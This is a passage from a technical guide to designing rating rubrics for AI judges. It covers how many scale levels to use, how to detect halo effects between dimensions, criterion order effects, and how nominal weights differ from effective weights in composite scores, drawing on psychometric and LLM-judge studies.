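Psychologists have studied the number of levels for about a century, mostly with questionnaires. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on eleven scales, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88, 0.86 and 0.89 for scales with two, three and four levels. It rose to 0.91 for five levels and 0.94 for eight and nine, then fell to 0.90 for a scale from 0 to 100. Scores from the longer scales also correlated slightly better with an overall rating of the business, but those differences were not statistically significant.

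In a much larger study, *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) found partly different results. They gave 3,434 junior high school students a test of career interests in ten formats, from five levels to a continuous line. The gains from adding levels slowed at about seven or eight, but the 101-level scale and the continuous line were the most reliable. They argue that earlier studies underestimated fine scales, partly because researchers often grouped continuous answers into categories before analysing them. Layout may also matter, since Preston and Colman's respondents circled a printed number on the shorter scales but had to write their own on the 101-level one.

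Other reviews tend to favour a moderate number of response options. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, which covers patient questionnaires, cites an analysis that found four to six options best because researchers who used longer scales usually had to merge some levels. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential review that considered two or three options too few and more than nine not worthwhile, but found no single number that suits every case.

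These results transfer only partly to AI judges. One argument against fine scales is that they tire or confuse people, which is less of a concern with software. The studies also measure how well a questionnaire distinguishes between the people who fill it in, whereas an AI judge has to distinguish between responses written by others.

### Comparisons of scales for AI judges

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested accept-or-reject verdicts, ratings from 1 to 5 and scores from 0 to 100 on 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B-A3B. The table gives the range across the judges.

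| Result | Accept or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random responses get the same score | 50–58% | 24–30% | 10–14% |
| Number of equally used levels with the same chance of a tie | 1.7–2.0 | 3.3–4.2 | 7.0–9.9 |
| Prompts on which responses tie for the top score | 77–78% | 60–66% | 40–47% |
| Top picks that match a best response in the reference scores | 48–51% | 48–58% | 54–62% |

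The second row is 1 divided by the first. A scale from 0 to 100 has about twenty times as many levels as one from 1 to 5, but by this measure its effective number of levels was only two to three times as large. The judges used no more than 37 of the 101 available numbers, and between 75 and nearly 100 per cent of their scores were multiples of five.

A random pick would match a best response 36 per cent of the time, so all three formats beat chance. The reference scores came from GPT-4. Each rating covered helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity together, so the results are evidence against a single yes-or-no verdict on overall quality, but weaker evidence about a checklist of specific requirements. When Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the responses each format selected, they could not detect a consistent difference between formats.

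Their study also shows that the choice between versions of Kendall's tau can change which rating format looks best. The formula in the first section, known as tau-a, divides by the number of all pairs. Tau-b, a common variant for rankings with ties, divides by a smaller number when there are ties, which makes coarse scales look better than they are. If the true order of three responses is a, b, c and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c, tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, although someone picking an accepted response at random would choose a only half the time. Accept-or-reject was the best of the formats for two of the three judges by tau-b, but the worst of the three in the table for every judge by tau-a.

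Changing a scale's numerical range can also change the ratings. Kim and colleagues kept the judge, instructions and responses fixed and tried 13 ranges. After conversion to a common 0–100 scale, 14.2 per cent of ratings differed by more than 10 points from the same response's rating on the 0–5 scale. Unusual ranges caused some of the largest shifts. When asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5 per cent of cases. This tendency to give certain numbers is another reason to doubt that equal numerical steps represent equal differences in quality.

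Telling the judge to give the maximum rating to a fully correct or excellent response helped. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent on mathematics problems. The share fell less on Arena-Hard, from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent.

In three families of open models, *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced an internal judgement that is shared by both formats. Separate, fragile pathways then turn that judgement into a 1–5 rating or a true-or-false label. The two formats may therefore give different results because of what happens after the model has assessed the response.

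Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared LLM judges' ratings on four scales with human ratings. They combined the four scales with ten models and three levels of detail in the instructions, which made 120 judge designs. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence. The table shows how far the judges' ratings were from the human averages, in points on the 1–7 scale.

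| Judge's scale | Sentiment | Toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The finer scales were closer to the human ratings, but part of that advantage comes from smaller rounding errors. The average of ten or fifteen people's ratings is usually not a whole number. If these averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, a perfect judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would still be off by about 0.25 points on average.

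Judges using the −3 to 3 scale gave toxicity ratings that were 0.31 points from the human average overall, compared with 0.13 on the 1–7 scale, even though both scales have seven levels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, since excluding it reduced the average shift from 0.19 to 0.07 points. More detailed instructions also reduced the problem.

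The best judge also depended on the scale. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. An evaluator who chooses a judge on one scale would need to retest it before using another.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked the scales differently. Twelve graduate students and six AI models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human and average AI ratings, on a measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.853 for the 0–5 scale, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. For answers to open-ended questions, however, the 0–10 scale did best. The study allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so its result concerns the range of numbers and is not evidence that six whole-number levels work better than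 101.

### Choosing between checks, described levels and fine scores

Yes-or-no checks suit requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as stating the maximum daily dose. A single check has only two possible results, but the number passed out of ten can take eleven values. Each check needs a clear cutoff, because wording can change how strict a judge is. In one test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, and were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average. With minimal instructions, 81 per cent of their mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with 52 per cent with the most detailed instructions.

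Levels that each have a description, often called anchored levels, suit qualities that come in degrees. Five levels are a reasonable start if the evaluator can say what separates each from the next. For safety in medical answers, a 3 might mean that the advice is sound but omits a warning some patients need, and a 4 might mean that it includes every important warning but states one vaguely. If the evaluator uses a seven-point scale but can't describe the difference between a 6 and a 7, the judge will probably invent one.

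A scale from 0 to 100 makes most sense for choosing between similar responses to the same prompt, where every tie leads to a random choice. Its numbers are hard to describe individually, so the evaluator should at least define several points along it, including the top. The evaluator can instead keep five described levels and either average several ratings of each response or weight the levels by the probabilities the judge assigns them. Gondara and colleagues note that either method would make a coarse scale nearly continuous.

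The evaluator can test the chosen scale on a few hundred responses by counting how often each level occurs and how often responses to the same prompt tie, then reading some of the tied responses to see whether they are equally good. If they differ in quality, more clearly defined levels or a finer scale may separate them. Responses that fully deserve the top score of 5 would also tie on a scale from 0 to 100, and only harder prompts can separate the models that wrote them.

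## Getting separate judgments and testing whether they are separate

A judge with well-defined scales for correctness, safety and clarity can still base all three ratings on one impression of the response. The composite would then amount to one rating repeated three times, and the safety scores would contain almost no information about safety. Evaluators usually check for this problem by measuring the correlations between dimensions, but a high correlation can have several causes.

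### Why dimension scores rise and fall together

The qualities may really occur together. A model that can reason correctly about how a drug works is more likely to give the right dose and to explain it clearly. In that case the scores should correlate, and the correlation doesn't need to be corrected.

The rubric may also describe the same quality under two criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used a rubric stating that short answers typically score higher on correctness and, separately, on conciseness. A judge that follows it will produce correlated scores. The rubric's definition of correctness also includes following instructions about style, although style is a separate criterion.

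Similar wording is a warning sign that two criteria are not being judged separately. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated the overall quality of each response and looked for pairs of criteria whose verdicts overlapped more than quality could explain. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share with this excess overlap was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

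The third cause is halo, in which the judge's general impression of a response affects its ratings on separate dimensions. For example, a judge may rate a response higher for safety because it is fluent. The usual advice to judge criteria separately goes back to research on human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites work on halo by Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981).

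Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found signs of halo in GPT-3.5. Its ratings of summaries on four qualities mostly correlated with one another more strongly than experts' ratings did. Its ratings of one quality sometimes matched experts' ratings of a different quality better than their ratings of the same one. Its explanations of its fluency ratings also mentioned other qualities.

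### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose that each rating is the sum of the response's true quality on that dimension (t), the judge's general impression of the response (h) and random error (e):

x₁ = t₁ + h + e₁

x₂ = t₂ + h + e₂

If the impression and the errors are unrelated to everything else, the covariance of the two ratings (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) is:

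covariance of x₁ and x₂ = covariance of t₁ and t₂ + variance of h

Suppose each rating has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error. The ratings correlate at 0.6 if there is no halo and the true qualities have a covariance of 0.6, but also if the true qualities are unrelated and the judge's impression has a variance of 0.6. Overlapping definitions have the same effect, because t₁ and t₂ then partly refer to the same feature.

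Correlations between models' average scores are even harder to interpret, because a better model may be better at everything. Suppose that differences between models make up 4 per cent of the variance in ratings on each of two dimensions, roughly the share that Anand found on open-ended prompts. Suppose also that these differences correlate at 0.95 across the two dimensions, but that the two ratings correlate at only 0.2 among responses from the same model. Over single responses, the correlation is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.23. After averaging over 400 prompts, most of the variation within models cancels out, and the correlation rises to 0.91. An evaluator who saw only the averages might conclude that the judge couldn't tell the dimensions apart.

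Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that ordinary factor analysis of a large public leaderboard produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for size.

The evaluator can remove the differences between models and between prompts before calculating the correlation:

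adjusted rating = rating − model's mean − prompt's mean + overall mean

All four terms refer to the same dimension. In the running example, correctness and safety correlate at −0.98 across the three models, but their adjusted ratings could correlate positively if the judge shows halo. Adjusted ratings still don't isolate halo, because an unusually careful answer can be both more correct and clearer than the same model's other answers.

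### Statistical tests

Dimensions have discriminant validity if their scores measure distinct qualities. The simplest check is the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of dimensions. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports one for five criteria over 210 attempts by AI agents. The correlations ran from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60, so the criteria were far from independent. But even the most correlated pair shared only 55 per cent of their variance (0.74²). In a separate analysis, each criterion added information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt.

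A low correlation from a small sample can also be misleading. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) compared six dimensions and found that one, a measure of the model's written reasoning, had no statistically significant correlation with any other. The largest of its correlations was 0.229 in absolute value. But with only 28 observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.229 runs from about −0.16 to 0.55, so this dimension could still overlap substantially with another.

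Random error lowers correlations, which can make two noisy ratings of the same quality look distinct. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(R₁ × R₂)

Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.60 to 0.93 if the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, but only to 0.65 if they are 0.95 and 0.90. The correction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. When a judge gives both ratings in one call, an error specific to that call can raise both, and the corrected correlation is then too high. Taking the correctness rating from one run and the clarity rating from another avoids this problem, but it does not remove a bias toward the response that recurs in every run.

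The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is for dimensions that each have several items, such as ten correctness checks and ten clarity checks. It compares correlations across dimensions with correlations within them:

HTMT = r̄₁₂ / √(r̄₁₁ × r̄₂₂)

Here r̄₁₂ is the average correlation between an item from one dimension and an item from the other, and r̄₁₁ and r̄₂₂ are the average correlations between different items of the same dimension. If correctness checks correlate with each other at 0.60, clarity checks correlate with each other at 0.50, and correctness checks correlate with clarity checks at 0.45, the ratio is 0.45/√(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.82. That is just under 0.85, a conventional limit that Feuer and colleagues also use. A ratio near 1 means that a correctness check is about as closely related to clarity checks as to other correctness checks. The ratio shows that the scores overlap, but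 it can't separate halo from real co-occurrence, because both raise it.

Factor analysis can also test whether two groups of checks measure different things. If they do, each group should load highly on its own factor and weakly on the other. Feuer and colleagues summarise this with a cross-loading ratio, a dimension's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other factor. They treat a ratio of 1 as no separation and 2 as strong separation.

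A single strong factor is ambiguous in the same way as a high correlation, since it could reflect the quality of the responses or the judge's impression of them. Factor analysis also needs more than one rating per dimension. With only three ratings, a one-factor model estimates three loadings from three correlations, so it will usually fit perfectly whether or not it is true.

An evaluator can use two judges to help separate halo from real co-occurrence, an idea that Campbell and Fiske developed in 1959. The evaluator correlates one judge's correctness ratings with the other judge's clarity ratings. An impression peculiar to one judge can't raise that correlation. If correctness and clarity correlate at 0.6 within each judge but at 0.2 between judges, and the judges agree well on each dimension, halo is a likely explanation.

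The check fails if both judges form the same impression, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared large language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

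### Damaging one quality at a time

A better way to separate the causes is to edit a response so that one quality gets worse and the others stay the same, then see which scores fall. The effect of an edit on criterion c is the average drop over N responses:

effect on c = (1/N) × Σ [score of original on c − score of edited version on c]

Hu and colleagues designed 18 such edits for summaries and similar texts, and had GPT-4 apply each of them to 1,000 texts. Misspelling words damages grammar, for example, while deleting a sentence damages informativeness. They arranged 11 qualities in a hierarchy because some contain others. Fluent text has to be grammatical, so misspellings should lower scores for both grammar and fluency, but not for informativeness. Human annotators checked the expected effects. The judges, including GPT-4, lowered scores that should have stayed the same.

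This table uses invented numbers to show how to read the results for the running example. Each number is the average change in a rating on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Edit to a medical answer | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the dose with a dangerous one | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Delete a necessary warning | −0.3 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Put the sentences in a confusing order | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

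The wrong dose should lower the scores for both correctness and safety. The confusing order leaves every fact and warning in place, so the 0.7 drop in the correctness score suggests a halo effect, unless the new order changes the answer's meaning. A person rating the same pair of answers can settle whether it does.

*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) ran this test on records of a stock-prediction agent's decisions. Each of six alterations targeted one of six dimensions in 60 five-day episodes. The score GPT 5.4 gave on the target dimension fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale, while the scores it gave on the other five fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points on average.

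The paper argues that some movement in the other scores is legitimate, because an agent that misreads the state of the market bases its later decisions on a false premise, which makes them worse too. This is reasonable, but an evaluator could use the same argument after the fact to excuse any amount of halo. Writing down beforehand which scores each edit should affect avoids this.

The target score also has to fall, because a judge that ignores every edit would show no halo. Such insensitivity is common. In Chen and colleagues' study of overclaiming, judges missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. Edits should also keep the length and format of a response roughly constant. In the same study, simple models using only the surface form of the responses reproduced 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a change in length alone might move scores.

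### Very high correlations on Arena-Hard Auto

In September 2025, Feuer and colleagues published a study of Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, using four AI judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. For each prompt, the judge compared a model's response with a baseline model's. In a single call, it gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict.

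For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the four judges was above 0.93. Factor analysis also showed high cross-loadings for most judges. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges cannot meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

That conclusion depends on whether the correlations were computed across individual judgments or across models' average scores, which the study does not make clear. The models in that part of the study ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Even if the judge were perfect, average scores on different criteria would correlate highly across these models, because a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph does worse on nearly every criterion.

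In another test relevant to halo, judges scored criteria one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that scoring all the criteria in one call did not cause the problem. The ranking could also have stayed similar because the better models were better on most criteria.

The judges date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. The study is good evidence that a published rubric can fail to produce distinct scores, but it can't show how often current judges have this problem.

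### Halo in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo more directly. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored every essay three times.

Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the essay's quality, the judge's severity (its tendency to score lower or higher than other judges), the competency's difficulty and the repetition. A residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. The model assigns each essay the same quality level for all judges, so a judge that favors a particular essay has positive residuals on several competencies at once. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the twelve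 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Residuals can correlate for other reasons. An essay with good grammar and vocabulary but a weak argument doesn't fit a single quality level, so even an ideal judge would have positive residuals on both language competencies. To avoid this problem, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The essays were the same both times, so their real qualities cannot explain the drop. The test was exploratory and small, and it did not show that the separate scores were more accurate.

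Sunkavalli also compared AI judges with trained people. The first comparison, which Sunkavalli chose before calculating any AI judge's halo, was between AI halo on the Portuguese essays and human halo on English ones. AI halo exceeded the human average of 0.148 by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10. But the AI judges and the people had rated different essays on different rubrics, so Sunkavalli collected AI ratings on two of the English essay sets that people had rated.

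| Residual halo | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set, so there is no credible evidence that AI judges are worse than trained people in this respect. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was chosen after the first result was known. Halo estimates also depend on which ratings the statistical model includes, so figures from different studies are not comparable. The same people's halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human ratings, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the AI ratings.

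The judges differed much more in severity. Their average scores spanned 219 points on ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Even two versions of the same model differed substantially, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

### The calculated composite and the overall verdict

An overall verdict is a holistic score, so the judge's weights are unknown. Feuer and colleagues tried to recover them with a regression, a method that finds the fixed weights that best predict one score from others:

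overall verdict = b₀ + b₁f₁ + … + b₅f₅ + remainder

Here f₁ to f₅ are the verdicts on the five criteria, and the remainder is the part of the overall verdict that they don't explain. Adding squares and products of the criterion scores explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance. The table gives the variance that neither version explained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance in overall verdicts |
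|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret these figures as a failure to follow the rubric. But the rubric required judges to decide, for each task and field, how much each criterion should count. A judge that put most of the weight on correctness in mathematics and on style in poetry would be following the rubric, yet a regression with fixed weights would leave some of its verdicts unexplained.

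A simple model gives the size of the unexplained share. Suppose that the five criteria have scores with equal variance, that every pair correlates at r, and that each criterion matters most for a fifth of the tasks. If the most important criterion for a task alone decides the verdict, the unexplained share is 0.8 × (1 − r). If it has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the share is (1 − r)/(2 + 3r).

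| Correlation between criteria | Leading criterion decides alone | Leading criterion has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.93 | 6% | 1% |

Weighting by field could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's 26 per cent if its criterion scores for single responses correlate only moderately. It could not account for the 87 to 90 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning, which is more than weighting would explain even if the criteria were unrelated. If the criteria correlate at 0.93 on single judgments, weighting by field explains almost nothing for any judge, because changing the weights hardly changes an average of nearly identical scores.

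Some of the remainder may come from data handling. Feuer and colleagues recorded a score as "no preference" when they couldn't extract it, which happened for 13 to 21 per cent of DeepSeek's scores in the settings without reasoning but less than 0.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Fitting separate weights for each kind of task would show how much of the rest reflects legitimate differences in weighting between tasks. The study defines such a regression, but the remainder reported above was calculated with fixed weights.

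In *What makes the whole?* (2026), Bhat and Varma tested four models with three prompts each on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The attribute scores explained 75.5 to 93.4 per cent of the variance in overall scores, a much closer relationship than Feuer and colleagues found. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge changes the weights less from task to task when it rates only summaries or only essays.

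However, the judges weighed the attributes differently from people. Kendall's tau between the judges' order of importance and people's was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship. Correlations between the attributes may explain part of this difference. If every pair of five attributes correlates at 0.93, the standard errors of their regression weights are about 3.4 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated attributes, so an order of importance based on those weights is partly noise.

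But Bhat and Varma also damaged individual attributes, and found that an overall score could be predictable from its parts yet fail to respond properly when one of them got worse. The rubric's structure explained 38.4 per cent of the variation in how judges combined attributes, while the choice of model explained 2.2 per cent. An evaluator who dislikes a judge's implicit weights may therefore gain more from redesigning the rubric than from switching models.

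The calculated composite is the safer choice for ranking models because its weights are public and the same for every model. An overall verdict is still useful as a check. Suppose a response gets 5 for correctness, 2 for safety and 4 for clarity. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its composite is 3.9. If the judge's overall verdict is 2, the judge may be treating poor safety as disqualifying, which would be a reason to consider a minimum safety score. Asking for the verdict in a separate call prevents the judge from adjusting it to match the ratings it has just given.

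### The order of the criteria

When a judge rates several criteria in one call, their order affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models rate stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. They rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's average score in its best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and reached 0.80 in one case.

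If the judge always rates clarity last and this lowers every model's clarity score by 0.3 points, the ranking stays the same, though a model just above a minimum required score might fall below it. The ranking can change if the drop differs between models, for example because the rating of the previous criterion influences the clarity rating more when a response is long.

Averaging ratings over different orders significantly improved their correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with the same number of ratings in a fixed order. Random orders worked about as well as a balanced set.

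The order in which a scale's levels are listed can also change the rating, for example when the description of a 5 comes before that of a 1. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging ratings over three orders of the levels gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement that averaging over ten did.

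According to Chen and colleagues, the winning team in the AEOLLM-2 competition found that reordering the criteria changed scores far more than rerunning the judge. The team had the judge rate one dimension per call, then averaged the scores from the original and reversed orders of that dimension's criteria.

### A procedure for separate scores

Before collecting scores, the evaluator can compare the definitions of the dimensions and make sure that each feature of a response counts under only one of them. For example, if missing warnings count under safety, the definition of correctness should exclude them.

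The judge should then rate each dimension in a separate call that includes only that dimension's definition and scale. Three models, 400 prompts and three dimensions would require 3,600 calls instead of 1,200. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the cost rises by a smaller factor than the number of calls. Where a dimension consists of several checks in one call, or separate calls are too expensive, the evaluator can repeat the call with the checks or dimensions in three or more random orders and average the results.

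Human-rated responses, known as anchors, can be used to check the judge. Two people could each rate about 100 responses, one dimension at a time, without seeing their ratings on the others. If correctness and clarity correlate at 0.3 in the human ratings and at 0.7 in the judge's ratings of the same responses, the judge probably adds halo, unless the human ratings are noisier.

Anchors also help correct severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, subtracting a judge's average difference from human scores on 30 essays reduced the typical error of its scores from 191 to 162 points, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Subtracting a constant leaves the correlations between dimensions unchanged, so this correction does not reduce halo.

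The final check is to damage one quality at a time in some of the anchor responses and have both the judge and the human raters rate the edited versions. The appropriate remedy depends on the results.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two definitions reward the same feature | Overlapping rubric | Rewrite the definitions and test again |
| An edit moves the right score for people but several scores for the judge | Halo | Use separate calls or try another judge |
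| An edit moves the target score for people but no score for the judge | Insensitive judge | Describe the levels more precisely or try another judge |
| People can't rate the dimensions separately, even with clear definitions | One quality under two names | Merge them into one dimension |
| Each edit moves the right score, but the dimensions still correlate | The qualities occur together | Keep both dimensions |

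Merging two dimensions matters most when both would go into the composite, which would otherwise count the same quality twice. But if the dimensions are distinct and the judge can't separate them, merging would hide the problem. Safety and clarity, for example, are different qualities, so a health service that needs a safety score would have to find a judge that can separate them or use human raters for safety.

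## Setting the weights

Giving each of three dimensions a weight of 1/3 does not make them count equally, because a dimension on which most responses get similar ratings adds little to the differences between composite scores.

### Nominal and effective weights

An evaluator can measure that influence by calculating each dimension's effective weight:

effective weight of dimension i = wᵢ × (covariance of xᵢ and the composite) / (variance of the composite)

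Here wᵢ is the nominal weight and xᵢ is the rating. The effective weights add up to 1. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces this definition to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang from 1968.

A dimension's covariance with the composite includes its own variance and its covariances with the other dimensions. Its effective weight therefore grows if its ratings are widely spread or correlate with ratings on the other dimensions.

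Suppose a judge rates many responses from one model on correctness, safety and clarity, which have equal nominal weights. Correctness correlates at 0.3 with safety and 0.6 with clarity, and safety correlates at 0.2 with clarity.

| | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Sum of covariances with the other two | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
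| Variance plus covariances | 1.63 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Effective weight | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Effective weight after standardizing | 37% | 29% | 35% |

Each effective weight in the fifth row is the fourth-row number above it divided by that row's total, 3.31. Safety has a third of the nominal weight but accounts for only 15 per cent of the variance.

Standardizing a dimension means subtracting its mean from each rating and dividing the result by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has a standard deviation of 1. This removes the differences in spread but not the correlations between dimensions, so safety still has the least effect on the composite score.

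Correlations between criteria can be enough to make the effective weights very different from the assigned ones. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who scores lecturers on publications, teaching and administration, all standardized and equally weighted. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the effective weights are 23 per cent for publications and 39 per cent for each of the other two.

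A larger nominal weight may not make a dimension dominant. A health service that wants to put safety first might choose weights of 0.3 for correctness, 0.5 for safety and 0.2 for clarity. In the table's example, the effective weights are then 48 per cent for correctness, 31 per cent for safety and 21 per cent for clarity.

An evaluator could give each dimension a third of the variance by raising safety's nominal weight further, with nominal weights of about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.28. But nominal weights also set the rate at which one dimension offsets another, and with these weights one point of safety would offset about 2.4 points of correctness. The evaluator can choose this rate or the shares of variance, but usually not both. In the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, stated weights hardly ever matched measured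 influence. Correlations often made it impossible to achieve the stated importance with any set of nonnegative weights.

When a composite serves as a decision rule, it is better to set the exchange rate between criteria than their effective weights. If all responses are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one ranks highest. Its low effective weight then reflects how little the responses differ in safety, which is a problem only if the publisher presents the ranking as largely a safety ranking.

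### Responses, models and noise

The effective weights in the table describe differences between one model's responses and don't carry over to differences between models. In the running example with equal weights, correctness adds 0.20 to A's composite relative to B's and clarity adds 0.10, while safety subtracts 0.33. Safety makes the largest difference, although it accounts for only 15 per cent of the variance between responses.

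Applying the formula to the mean ratings of A, B and C gives effective weights of −8 per cent for correctness, 58 per cent for safety and 50 per cent for clarity. The more correct models have slightly lower composites, mainly because their safety ratings are lower, so correctness has a negative effective weight. With nominal weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective weights are 146, −106 and 61 per cent.

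Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights because a negative number can't be a share. They prefer the correlation ratio, the average proportion by which the composite's variance would fall if one dimension stayed fixed. When the relationship between the dimension and the composite is a straight line, this ratio is their squared correlation. For the responses in the table, it is 0.80 for correctness, 0.28 for safety and 0.68 for clarity. These values are never negative, but they don't add up to 1 because correlated dimensions account for some of the same variance. For a handful of models, the weighted differences between each pair of models are easier to interpret than either measure.

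A component's effective weight can also differ between true-score variance and error variance. In *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2016) works through a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four written ones. The multiple-choice part supplies 60 per cent of the score range and 58 per cent of the true-score variance, but only 32 per cent of the error variance. The other 68 per cent comes from the four written questions.

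A rubric could have the same imbalance if its judge is consistent about correctness but erratic about tone. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights treat every criterion as equally reliable. Some methods therefore choose weights to reduce error or maximize reliability, and the next section covers them.

### What standardizing does to a leaderboard

Standardizing changes how much a point on one dimension counts relative to a point on another. With the standard deviations in the table, standardizing and then weighting equally ranks responses in the same order as weighting the original ratings by 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29. One point of safety then counts as much as two points of correctness, only because the responses differ less in safety.

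Standardizing also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the evaluator standardizes the mean ratings of A, B and C, then adds a weak fourth model, D, which scores 2.4 for correctness, 3.9 for safety and 2.6 for clarity. The table shows the order of the original three models with equal weights. D comes last in every case.

| Scores | Without D | With D |
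|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Standardized | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Min-max | A, B, C | B, C, A |

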